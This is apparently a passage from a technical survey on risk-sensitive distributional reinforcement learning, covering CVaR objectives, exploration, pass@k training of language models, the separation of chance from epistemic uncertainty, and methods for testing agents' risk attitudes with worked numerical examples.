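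An offline test used twenty years of prices for US shares, gold and cash, with data recorded from an agent trained to maximise returns. On the held-out final years, the offline agent trained for the mean had a CVaR of 0.8 at level 0.2, while one trained mainly for CVaR reached 30.7 and cut the largest fall in portfolio value from 24% to 15%. Dividing the money equally between the three assets did better still, with a CVaR of 40.8, a largest fall of 3.6% and a higher mean return than the two most cautious agents. According to the paper, the recorded agent rarely diversified, so the offline agents could not learn to do so, even with a risk-averse objective.

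### When to use gradients

Policy gradients guarantee at most a local optimum within the class of policies that the designer allows. The coin example from the section on time consistency shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose the agent gambles after tails with probability p and otherwise takes the sure 0.01. Its CVaR at level 0.4, judged from the start, is

- 0.01 − 0.00625p if p is at most 0.4
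- 0.6125p − 0.2375 if p is above 0.4

If p starts at 0.5, gradient ascent raises it to 1 and reaches the best CVaR of 0.375, which greedy distorted action selection misses. Starting from 0.3, it lowers p to 0, where the CVaR is only 0.01. Poor local optima like this are common with risk-averse objectives. When g is concave, the value of a mixture of two policies is a convex function of the mixing probability, so probabilities of 0 and 1 can both be local optima.

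With a convex g, the value is a concave function of this probability, so every local maximum is global. In the earlier example of the average over the best half of outcomes, the optimal policy chose the 20% chance of 10 with probability 0.625. Gradient ascent finds this mixture from any starting probability. The gradient formula applies to any differentiable distortion with a finite slope, whether or not it is concave.

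Muni and colleagues point out that most CVaR gradient methods search only policies that depend on the current state, which can exclude the best policy. Mead and colleagues remove this limit by adding the reward accumulated so far to the policy's input.

Policy gradients are a good choice when actions are continuous or very numerous, when the best policy must be stochastic, or when the objective has no usable Bellman equation. They are also useful for adjusting the risk sensitivity of a policy that is already good. For CVaR in a small environment, a value-based method with a full search over thresholds is usually better, because it can find the global optimum and learn from old data.

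## Effects on exploration

An agent learns only about the actions it tries, so a distortion that changes its choices also changes its data. If the designer wants to maximize the distorted return, this side effect can speed up learning or block it. If the designer wants a high mean return, the agent uses the distortion only to collect better data and has to drop it as training proceeds.

### Cautious and bold agents on Atari

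In an early test from 2018, Dabney and colleagues trained IQN with several distortions on six Atari games and scored every agent by its ordinary average return. Both risk-averse agents scored much higher than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, although the more cautious one (CVaR at level 0.1) scored somewhat lower than the risk-neutral agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking agent, a Wang transform with η = 1.5, was expected to explore more, but it scored well below the risk-neutral agent on three of the six games.

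No agent could beat a risk-neutral agent that had finished learning on this score, so caution must have helped during learning. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which brings more reward in many games, but they leave the question open. The test does not isolate exploration, because each distortion also changed the learning target and the final policy. The advantage on Asterix may also be fragile, since Lim and Malik's greedy CVaR agent had a lower mean score on that game than their risk-neutral agent.

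*QUOTA* (Zhang and Yao, 2019) uses two small tasks to show that either attitude to risk can speed up exploration. In both, the agent starts at one end of a row of states. In each state it can move on or stop, and reaching the far end gives a reward of 10.

In the first task, each move gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and stopping gives exactly 0. Until the agent has reached the far end, both actions look equally good on average. An optimistic agent, which ranks actions by a high quantile, prefers to move, while a pessimistic one, which uses a low quantile, prefers to stop. Suppose the row takes ten moves and the agent picks a random action 10% of the time. The optimistic agent moves with probability 0.95 in each state and reaches the end in 60% of episodes. An agent indifferent between the two actions reaches it about once in a thousand episodes, and the pessimistic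 agent about once in 10¹³.

In the second task, each move gives a reward of -0.1 and stopping gives a random reward with mean 0. The optimistic agent stops because it gives more weight to high rewards, while the pessimistic agent keeps moving because stopping is riskier. In the experiments, the agent that explored best in each task did badly in the other as the row got longer, and agents that used the mean did badly in both. The second task fits the explanation about staying alive, in which caution helps exploration when the risky action ends the episode.

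Zhang and Yao's agent divides the quantiles of the return distribution into groups and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose which group to act on. In tests on 49 Atari games, its final score was more than 3% higher than QR-DQN's in 23 and more than 3% lower in 14. The agent tended to choose different groups at different stages of training, and neither the mean nor the median dominated its choices.

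Later tests also favour moderate or adjustable caution. Markowitz (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, tested policy gradients with different risk profiles in six simulated environments with safety hazards. Moderately pessimistic objectives improved exploration, and without any limit on cost, they reduced cost and raised total reward. Markowitz argues that pessimism keeps training focused on situations the agent handles badly. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the agent's risk level at every step according to how unfamiliar the situation was. In simulated locomotion tasks, this cut failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared with both risk-aware and risk-neutral agents.

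### Optimism about chance that never shrinks

Many exploration methods follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent tries the action whose mean return could plausibly be the highest. This uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge and shrinks as it collects data. The upper tail of a learned return distribution is a convenient but imperfect substitute for an optimistic estimate of the mean, because it also reflects randomness in the environment, which more data does not reduce.

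Suppose action A always returns 10, while action B returns 5 or 13 with equal probability, so its mean is 9. The distortion g(u) = u² values an action by the expected value of the better of two draws. B is then worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 13 = 11, and the agent prefers it. More data only make the agent surer that B is worth 11, so it never switches to A. If the agent instead adds a bonus of two standard errors to the estimated mean, B's score after n tries is about 9 + 8/√n, because its returns have a standard deviation of 4. This score falls below 10 after 64 tries, and from then on the agent picks A.

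In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested an agent that chose among ten actions by adding a constant multiple of each action's standard deviation to its mean. The best action had a standard deviation of 1 and the others had 5. The agent kept favouring the noisier actions and did poorly.

### Decaying bonuses

Mavrin and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the bonus over time. At step t, their agent picks the action with the highest

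mean + c_t σ₊, where c_t = c √(log t / t)

Here σ₊ measures how far the upper half of the quantiles spreads above the median. The schedule decays at the same rate as errors in the estimated quantiles, so the part of the bonus caused by randomness in the returns also vanishes at that rate.

Across 49 Atari games, with three runs of 40 million frames per game, this agent collected 483% more reward than QR-DQN on average over the course of training. It also did better on 12 of 14 hard games. The average is probably a poor guide to a typical game, because a few very large gains, such as the one on Venture, can dominate it. On Venture, the agent did much worse when c_t stayed constant at 1 or 5, which suggests that decaying c_t helps.

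The case for using only the upper half of the distribution is weaker. Mavrin and colleagues tested this approach on actions with skewed rewards and reported that it beat a bonus based on the full variance. That result is hard to explain because, in the set-up they describe, the best action has a short upper tail and the others have long ones, so the upper-half bonus should steer the agent away from the best action.

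The right value of c also depends on the scale of the returns. In the two-action example, if c_t multiplies the standard deviation of 4, the bonus for B falls below the gap of 1 between the means after about 70 steps with c = 1 and about 530,000 steps with c = 50.

In *Pitfall of Optimism*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) tested the decaying bonus on a task with almost the same rewards. Two moves left earn about 10, and two moves right earn about 5 or 13. With c = 50, the agent kept going right and learned little about the better option in 20,000 steps. Cho and colleagues conclude that a decaying schedule does not solve the underlying problem, because the agent is already exploiting what it knows by the time it starts to try other actions. The calculation above suggests a simpler cause, that the bonus was still too large when the experiment ended.

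### Random risk criteria

Cho and colleagues avoid a lasting bias towards risk by changing the agent's attitude at random. Their method, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), modifies QR-DQN in three steps:

1. It draws random non-negative weights for the N quantiles, which average 1.
2. It picks the action with the highest weighted average of quantiles.
3. It updates its estimates with the undistorted return distribution of that action.

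Each set of weights defines a distortion function, so the agent is sometimes risk-averse, sometimes risk-seeking, and sometimes a mixture of the two. The weights approach 1 as training continues. Cho and colleagues prove that the estimated means converge to the risk-neutral optimum if the perturbations shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Their schedule, proportional to t^(−1.001), barely meets this condition. Because the proof assumes that every state-action pair is updated at every iteration, it shows that the random distortions don't prevent convergence, but not that they speed up exploration.

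In the left-or-right task, PQR found the better option and estimated its returns accurately. Multiplying the decaying bonus by a random number that could be negative also removed the earlier agent's bias toward the right. PQR was much less sensitive to its initial setting than either version of the bonus, because a weighted average of quantiles stays within the range of the learned returns.

The Atari tests covered 55 games and 50 million frames. The table gives scores as percentages of the human baseline. In the "sticky" version, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which adds randomness to an otherwise nearly deterministic game.

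| Agent | Mean, standard | Median, standard | Mean, sticky | Median, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 559 | 118 | 562 | 93 |
| PQR | 1121 | 124 | 962 | 123 |
| IQN | 902 | 131 | 940 | 124 |

QR-DQN is the fairest comparison, because PQR differs from it only in how it explores. PQR beat QR-DQN on 39 of the 55 standard games. It doubled the mean score on these games but raised the median by only 6 points, so most of the gain came from a few games with very high scores. The games with sticky actions are better evidence, since the median there rose by 30 points.

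### Learning a cautious policy

When CVaR is the final objective, the agent can avoid actions it needs to learn about. Suppose a safe action always returns 2. A new action returns 4 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR at level 0.2 is 3 and the agent should prefer it. If the agent tries the new action five times, there is a 23% chance that it sees at least one 0 and estimates the CVaR as 0. It then returns to the safe action and collects no more data on the new one, so it never corrects the estimate. A risk-neutral agent that had seen one 0 would estimate a mean of 3.2 and keep choosing the new action. Policy gradient methods have a related problem, because the CVaR gradient can vanish when the worst outcomes are all equal.

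In 2020, Ramtin Keramati and colleagues proposed being optimistic about the distribution while remaining cautious about risk. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) sets out their adjustment. It lowers the estimated cumulative distribution function F by an amount c everywhere below the highest possible return b:

F(x) becomes max(F(x) − c, 0) for x < b

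This adjustment moves probability c from the worst outcomes to b. If the true distribution function is within c of the estimate, every quantile of the adjusted distribution is at least as high as the corresponding true quantile, so its value is at least as high under any distorted expectation.

In the example, let c be 0.67/√n after n tries, so c is about 0.3 after five. If four tries returned 4 and one returned 0, the adjustment removes the 20% of zeros and another 10% from the fours. The worst fifth of the adjusted distribution is then all fours, so the agent values the new action at 4 and tries it again. As n grows, c shrinks and the value approaches the true CVaR of 3.

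Suppose instead that the new action returns 0 a fifth of the time, so its true CVaR is 0. Once c is below 0.2, the action's optimistic value is about 20c, which drops below 2 once c is below 0.1. The agent stops choosing the action after about 45 tries, of which about nine returned 0. Optimism leads to a cautious policy faster, but during training the agent takes the risks that the policy will later avoid. This is acceptable in a simulator but may not be with real patients.

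The 2022 paper uses the same adjustment for the entropic risk measure. It proves that, with high probability, the algorithm's estimates at the start of an episode are never below the best achievable value.

### The best of k answers

Developers of language models often let a model answer a question several times and keep the best answer. Max@k is the expected highest reward among k answers, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of them is correct. Both are distorted expectations of the reward on a given prompt, with the risk-seeking distortion function g(u) = uᵏ.

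*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which training for the best of two samples changes which policy is best. One policy always scores 6. The other has a mean of 5 but an expected best-of-two score of 7.5, as it would if it scored 0 or 10 with equal chance. The first policy is better under ordinary training, which maximizes the mean, and the second is better under best-of-two training.

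If answers are simply right or wrong and the model is right with probability w, pass@k is the risk function itself:

r(w) = 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

On a single prompt, raising the success probability w raises pass@k for every k, so the same policy is best for all k. Across many prompts, the best policy can depend on k because one network has to answer them all. Suppose model A always solves one of two prompts and never the other, while model B solves each 40% of the time. Model A has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%, while model B has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@8 of 98%.

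Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient weights each correct answer by k(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹, the slope of r. With k = 8, this weight is greater than 1 only if the model solves the prompt less than about 26% of the time, so training shifts towards hard prompts.

A simpler estimator gives all k answers in a group the reward of the best one. Wrong answers then get credit for appearing next to a right one, which Zhang and colleagues call hitchhiking. The simple estimator has the correct average, so hitchhiking adds noise but no bias. RSPO (risk-seeking policy optimisation) removes this noise by giving wrong answers a weight of 0. If c of n sampled answers are correct, it estimates the weight of each correct answer without bias as

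k × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 16 and k = 4, the weight is 3.2 if two answers are correct, 0.49 if eight are, and 0 if fourteen or more are.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. RSPO beat the simple estimator throughout, and the simple estimator got worse as k grew, as the hitchhiking explanation predicts. RSPO tended to do best when k was the same in training and testing, and its answers stayed more varied. Some of the benchmark questions had probably been in the model's original training data, but the results held up on two newer sets of questions.

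### An exponential alternative

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use an exponential utility instead of a power distortion:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × reward)], with β > 0

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this equals the distorted expectation with r(w) = log(1 + w(e^β − 1))/β. The slopes of the risk functions show how much an improvement on each prompt counts:

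| Objective | Model right 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Both risk-seeking objectives give more weight to hard prompts, but the exponential one still provides a useful training signal on easy ones. Jiang and colleagues expect this to protect pass@1, which can fall when a pass@k method stops training on prompts that the model usually solves.

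Ordinary training can get stuck on an answer that is good but not the best. Suppose a model gives an answer worth 0.6 with probability 80%, one worth 0 with probability 19%, and the best answer, worth 1, with probability 1%. In a simple softmax policy, one gradient step of size 1 lowers the probability of the best answer to 0.95%, because the update mostly strengthens the common answer worth 0.6. With β = 8, the same step raises it to 1.04%. In the paper's test with 100 possible actions, agents with β below 4 stayed at a reward of 0.6, and those with β of 4 or more reached 1. Very large values of β slowed learning.

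All the spread in this test comes from the policy's own random choices. The same is true of mathematics problems with a reliable checker, because a correct answer is still correct when the model repeats it. A risk-seeking objective therefore favours answers the model can learn to give every time, whereas the agent in the earlier two-action example could not learn to get 13 from action B. But if the reward model is noisy, the highest score among k answers may be partly a scoring error, and the original problem with optimism recurs.

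Jiang and colleagues built their objective into GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. They compared the resulting method, RS-GRPO, with pass@k methods published in 2025 by Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues and by Zhipeng Chen and colleagues. The table shows average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks for two models trained on the same problems.

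| Method | 1.5B model: pass@1 | 1.5B model: pass@32 | 7B model: pass@1 | 7B model: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.7 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| RS-GRPO | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 3 to 4.5 points over GRPO without a real loss in pass@1. The pass@k methods gained more in pass@32 on the larger model but did not improve its pass@1.

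With more than 256 attempts per question (k > 256), several models did worse after GRPO than before any reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to training for k = 1 and testing at a larger k. RS-GRPO reversed the decline for three of the models, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still did no better at high k than before training. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from where these two models started.

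The 7B mathematics model also gave a wider range of answers after RS-GRPO than after GRPO. It never solved 8% of prompts after GRPO but solved them up to 40% of the time after RS-GRPO, while the reverse was true for 3%. It always solved another 3% after GRPO but only usually after RS-GRPO, and the reverse was true for 1%.

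## Separating chance in the environment from ignorance about it

A cautious agent may avoid an action because its outcome is random, or because the agent knows too little about it. More data reduces the agent's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) but not the randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty). A distortion function can apply to either kind of uncertainty, and the choice between them can reverse the agent's decisions.

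In principle, a learned return distribution represents only aleatoric uncertainty. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, point out that IQN outputs a single best-fitting estimate of this distribution without measuring how uncertain that estimate is. If a fair coin lands heads on its only toss, the best-fitting distribution gives heads a probability of 1. For an action the agent has never tried, the output depends on the network's initial weights and how it generalises from other actions.

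In practice, the spread also contains approximation error. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on three small Atari-like games and looked for states where the two actions with the highest means seemed to involve a risk trade-off, meaning that neither was better at every quantile. Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of these states and played each action 2,000 times. Among the 2% of states with the largest apparent trade-offs for QR-DQN, the real returns ruled out a trade-off of that size in 84% of states in two games and 66% in the third. None of the 735 states examined for this agent had a confirmed trade-off.

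The same audit confirmed 97% of the cases in a corridor where the agent chose between a sure reward and gambles with the same mean, so the learned CVaR almost always identified the safer action there. Quantile networks can therefore learn real differences in risk when the observation reveals them. The three games probably offer few such differences between the best actions, so most of the differences the networks learned in those games were errors.

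### Two coins

Coin A pays 0 or 1 with known even odds. Coin B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent can bet on one toss and uses CVaR at level 0.5.

| Where the agent applies CVaR | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| To the predictive distribution, which mixes all models of the coin | 0 | 0 |
| To chance inside each model, then averages over models | 0 | 0.5 |
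| Across models, after averaging over chance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inside each model and again across models | 0 | 0 |

The coins rank equally under the predictive distribution because both pay 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that dislikes only chance prefers B, which involves none, while an agent that dislikes only ignorance prefers A because it knows A's average payoff.

A and B no longer tie if the agent has to bet on the same coin ten times. A's CVaR is then 3.8, the average of the worst half of its totals, while B's is 0 because its total is either 0 or 10. Good and bad luck partly cancel over repeated tosses, but a wrong belief about the coin affects every toss.

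If the agent may switch coins, it can toss B once, keep it if it yields 1, and otherwise switch to A. The worst half of outcomes consists of a failed toss of B followed by nine tosses of A, so the CVaR is 4.5. Even a very cautious agent can have reason to try something unknown if it can act on what it learns.

The objective in the last row of the table can be much more cautious than the one in the first. A third coin pays 1 either with probability 0.6 or always, again with even prior odds. Its predictive CVaR is 0.6, but applying CVaR inside each model gives 0.2 or 1, and applying it again across models gives 0.2. The results differ because a single CVaR at level 0.5 can at most double the probability of a loss, while two layers can quadruple it.

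### Ensembles of return distributions

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful the members should agree, so their disagreement is a rough measure of ignorance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes how William Clements and colleagues split the total variance of the members' quantiles into two parts:

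- aleatoric variance = the variance, over quantile levels, of the members' average quantile
- epistemic variance = the average, over quantile levels, of the variance between members

For coin A, every member should predict 0 at the lower levels and 1 at the upper ones, so the aleatoric variance is 0.25 and the epistemic variance is 0. If half the members predict a sure 0 for coin B and the other half a sure 1, the average quantile is 0.5 at every level. The aleatoric variance is then 0 and the epistemic variance is 0.25.

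Networks trained on similar data can also agree by accident where they have no data. Hoel and colleagues therefore add a different fixed random network to each member's output. Training cancels its effect in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones. Their agent switches to a predefined backup policy if either kind of variance exceeds a limit. In simulated intersections with blocked views, it could trade risk against speed and recognise situations outside its training. However, their method measures ignorance only by disagreement about the mean. If one member predicts 0.5 with certainty and another predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability, this measure is 0, while the split above gives an epistemic variance of 0.0625.

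Eriksson and colleagues use an ensemble to distort the return instead of setting a limit on variance. Their agent, SENTINEL, trains four C51 networks, each on about a third of the data. It distorts each network's return distribution and then distorts the four resulting values again. They tested it in a driving simulator with ten other cars:

| Agent | Crashes | CVaR of the return at level 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
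| One network, mean return | 840 | 19.5 |
| Four networks, mean return | 617 | 20.9 |
| Four networks, distortion inside each only | 646 | 21.5 |
| Four networks, distortion inside each and across them | 341 | 24.2 |

Distorting only the chance in the environment did not reduce crashes compared with the risk-neutral ensemble, but adding a distortion across networks almost halved the number of crashes. The standard errors ranged from 44 to 150 crashes, so this reduction is probably real. The test had no agent that distorted only across networks, so it does not show whether both distortions were necessary.

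SENTINEL also weights its networks by how reliable they seem. As printed, the algorithm multiplies each network's value by its weight before applying the distortion, so a network with a low weight looks like a bad outcome when returns are positive. The weights should be used as probabilities instead.

An ensemble does not repair poor return distributions automatically. Prasad found that neither ensembling nor risk-sensitive training nor recalibration made the apparent trade-offs usable.

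### CVaR with learning during the episode

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the predictive distribution of a whole episode's return. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments, updates it after every step, and accounts for future updates when it plans. In the coin example, such an agent can find the plan of trying B once.

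They prove that this CVaR equals the mean return against an adversary who can change both the prior and the transition probabilities. For any environment and any path through it, the product of the factors by which the adversary scales these probabilities may not exceed 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the adversary could make a bad environment four times as likely and a bad sequence of events within it five times as likely. The designer therefore sets one level of caution for both kinds of uncertainty.

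One test is a game with six bets and an unknown probability of winning. The agent starts with 10 units of money. Under its prior, it will probably win nearly every bet or lose nearly every bet, and the chance of six losses in a row is about 1.9%. A planner that replaces the prior with the average probability of winning calculates this chance as one in 1.8 million because it treats the losses as independent.

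At level 0.03, the planner that used the average probability had a CVaR of 0, while Rigter and colleagues' agent kept almost all of its starting money. At level 0.2, the two CVaRs (20.1 and 19.3) differed by less than the standard error. In a navigation task with unknown traffic, their agent reached a CVaR of 27.8 at level 0.2, compared with 20.4 for the planner that used average traffic and 21.5 for one that maximised the mean. The agent's mean return was 38.3, against 50.2 for the mean-maximising planner.

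The method takes over three minutes of computation per episode on this small map. Its search also lets the agent see how much of the budget the adversary has left, as Chow and colleagues' method does. Hau and colleagues' counterexample therefore applies, and the values the method computes can be too high. This does not affect the results above, because they come from simulated episodes.

### Distorting across transition models

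At every step, Queeney and Benosman average over chance within each transition model and apply the distortion only across models. Their agent needs only one training environment. For each transition it observes, it creates five variants by changing the size of the movement by up to 20% in either direction. It then ranks the variants by estimated value and gives the worse ones more weight.

They trained agents on five simulated robot tasks with a safety limit, then changed the robots' physical properties. Standard safe reinforcement learning met the limit in 51% of the tests, and the new method met it in 80%. Averaging over the variants without the distortion achieved 74%, so most of the improvement came from training on varied transitions. The distortion added 6 percentage points and reduced average costs from 67% to 51% of the standard method's. Training against an adversary met the limit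 in 82% of the tests, but the adversary has to interfere with the robot during training, which may be dangerous outside a simulator.

In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) apply separate coherent risk measures to chance and to ignorance at each step. They illustrate this with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. The inner measure covers the poorest 5% under each possible distribution, and the outer measure covers the worst half of the distributions. As data accumulate, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true model and the outer measure stops mattering.

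Their experiments fit this prediction. In a betting game and an inventory task, replacing the outer mean with CVaR made the agent more robust to changed probabilities but did not noticeably affect the policy it finally learned in the original environment. In a test on real prices, an agent hedging two Chinese stock index options lost 401 and 190 yuan with CVaR as the outer measure, and 96 and 99 yuan with the mean. A standard hedging formula lost 455 and 253 yuan. Both options covered the same year, so the test shows that caution can be expensive but provides little evidence about protection in a bad year.

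### Robustness and its limits

The adversary in Rigter and colleagues' proof illustrates the robustness of coherent risk measures. A coherent distortion of chance protects against a set of alternative probabilities, even if the agent has no explicit measure of its ignorance. For CVaR at level 0.05, no outcome in this set can be more than 20 times as likely as the model predicts.

The protection does not extend to outcomes that have zero probability under the model. If a coin has landed heads ten times and the model predicts only heads, a bet of 1 on heads has a CVaR of 1 at every level. The set of alternatives also allows the same errors after ten observations as after ten million, so the agent may be too bold early on and too cautious later.

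Small errors can also compound. If each of 100 transitions on a path is 5% more likely than the model predicts, the whole path is about 131 times as likely, which exceeds the limit of 20 for a static CVaR. A nested CVaR allows a factor of 20 at every step, so it covers these errors, but it also makes the agent guard against very implausible ones.

The best precautions can depend on which alternative distributions an agent guards against. In the inventory task of Han and colleagues, the best risk-neutral policy restocks to 8 units when stock falls to 2. An agent that uses CVaR at level 0.2 restocks to 8 units when stock falls to 5. An agent that prepares for the worst demand distribution close to the estimated one restocks to 7 units when stock falls to 4.

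*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) treats risk and robustness separately. It uses a distortion for risk, and for robustness it takes the worst case over all outcome distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the model's. These distributions can include outcomes that the model rules out. Limiting the distance alone is not enough to change the agent's choices. For CVaR, the worst case lowers the value of every action by ε/√α, so their ranking stays the same. The paper therefore also considers the worst case over distributions with the same mean and variance as the model's, which makes the penalty depend on the action.

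### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline agents tend to overvalue actions that their data hardly cover, and they cannot correct the mistake by trying those actions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes the same problem in agents that optimise their policies inside a learned model. Making an agent averse to its own ignorance about the environment counteracts this overvaluation.

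For example, five models may all value a familiar action at 10 but value an unfamiliar one at 2, 8, 12, 18 and 25. The unfamiliar action has the higher mean, 13, but its CVaR at level 0.4 is only 5, so a cautious agent chooses the familiar one. Exploration bonuses instead reward this disagreement, which makes sense only if the agent can collect more data.

Rigter presents two ways to keep an offline agent close to its data. RAMBO trains the model as an adversary to generate pessimistic outcomes for actions outside the data. *One Risk to Rule Them All* instead optimises a risk measure, which can make the agent cautious about both kinds of uncertainty, but this approach needs models that disagree where data are missing. If all five models wrongly valued the unfamiliar action at 15, the agent would choose it at any CVaR level. Penalties for departing from the recorded actions, as in the spectral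 actor-critic, do not depend on such disagreement.

### Adding data as a test

A designer can find out which kind of uncertainty an agent reacts to by giving it more data about the same actions and checking whether it becomes less cautious. One measure of caution is the gap between an action's mean return and its distorted value.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how fast this gap should shrink for an agent that averages over chance and applies CVaR across models. They proved that the agent underestimates the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. In a single-step problem, the gap after n tries of an action is about

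σφ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (α√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the action's returns and φ is the standard normal density. (Wang and Zhou write α for what is 1 − α here.)

The earlier action returns 5 or 13 with equal probability, so σ is 4. At level 0.2, the gap is about 0.56 after 100 tries and 0.056 after 10,000. An agent that applies CVaR to chance values the action at 5 instead of its mean of 9, and this gap of 4 remains however often it tries the action.

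| Where the distortion applies | Gap as data accumulate |
|---|---|
| Chance inside each model | Settles at a positive value if the outcome is random |
| Models that the agent updates from data | Falls towards 0, halving with every fourfold increase in data |
| Both, or the predictive distribution | Falls to the part that comes from chance |
| Variants of the environment that the designer fixed | Does not fall towards 0 |

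Queeney and Benosman's agent belongs in the last row. It applies its distortion across models, but the designer chooses how much the models vary because they represent changes that may occur after training. Persistent caution therefore does not prove that an agent is reacting to chance.

Caution can also come from approximation error. In Prasad's audit, the false trade-offs appeared early in training and differed between runs. The designer should therefore repeat the test with several random seeds. If the caution persists but moves to different states in each run, it probably comes from the network rather than the environment.

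## Testing whether an agent has the intended risk attitude

A trained agent can act cautiously without maximising the objective its designer chose. The optimiser may have produced the wrong policy, the learned return distributions may be inaccurate, or the code may apply a different distortion from the intended one. The optimiser is the easiest to test first, because the tester can calculate the right policy for a small problem.

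### Small problems with known answers

For a small problem, a program can list every policy, calculate each one's exact return distribution, and find the best policy under the static objective. The list must include policies that react to past outcomes. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, a three-step policy specifies an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. There are 32,768 policies for four steps and about two billion for five, so the practical limit is about four steps. If g is not concave, the search also has to cover random mixtures of policies.

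A good test problem produces different scores for different mistakes. In the earlier example where the first reward is 0 or 4, the four deterministic policies have CVaRs at level 0.4 of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.875. An agent that scores 1.5 is ignoring its past reward, and a score of 1 suggests greedy selection or a threshold search that stopped early.

The counterexamples in Marthe and colleagues' proof can serve as templates for testing other distortions. The earlier preference reversal under the squared risk function becomes such a test if the coin flip for the 200 comes before the choice. The best policy is then worth 68.75, while a greedy agent gets 35. The tester should run the real training code on these tests with several random seeds, since a separate toy implementation might not have the same fault.

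### Fresh episodes instead of the critic

The agent's own critic is an unreliable measure of its policy. It is trained partly on its own predictions, and the agent tends to pick actions whose values the critic overestimates. A critic with fixed quantiles can also miss rare, large losses. The lowest of N quantiles estimates the level 1/(2N), which is 0.0025 for N = 200. Suppose an episode returns −1,000 with probability 0.001 and 10 otherwise. All 200 quantiles are 10, so even a perfectly trained critic estimates the CVaR at level 0.05 as 10. The true value is 0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.98 × 10 = −10.2.

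The tester should therefore freeze the policy, run it in new episodes under deployment conditions, and sort the n returns. Weighting the returns by the increases in g, as in the ten-episode example, and adding them up gives an estimate of the distorted expectation. This estimate has the small-sample bias that Cao and colleagues set out to avoid. If g is concave, the estimate is too high on average, so it makes a cautious agent look slightly better than it is. For the squared risk function and the even gamble between −100 and 200, the bias is 75/n. With ten episodes, the estimate averages −17.5 instead of −25, but with 1,000 episodes the bias is below 0.1.

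Random error usually matters more. A test of 1,000 episodes leaves only 50 in the worst 5%. If returns are normal with standard deviation σ, the CVaR estimate has a standard error of about 0.078σ. This is 2.5 times the standard error of the mean, so estimating the CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many episodes. Calculating the standard error from the 50 tail returns alone gives 0.053σ, which is too small because it ignores the uncertainty about where the tail begins.

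Rare disasters make the estimate much less reliable. In the example above, 1,000 episodes contain no disaster 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the estimated CVaR is then 10. They contain exactly one disaster another 37% of the time, which lowers the estimate to −10.2. With two disasters, it is −30.4. It takes 2,995 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

If a disaster never occurs in the test, the tester can still bound its probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) applies to yes-or-no errors. After n episodes without a disaster, the upper limit on its probability at confidence 1 − δ is 1 − δ^(1/n). For 1,000 such episodes, the probability could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A tester who controls the simulator can use fewer episodes by making dangerous conditions more frequent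 and reweighting the results, as Greenberg and colleagues did in training.

### A confidence bound for CVaR

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give a bound that is easy to interpret. Rewritten for returns, it is

CVaR at level α ≥ (1 − ε/α) × Ĉ(α − ε) + (ε/α) × a, with ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

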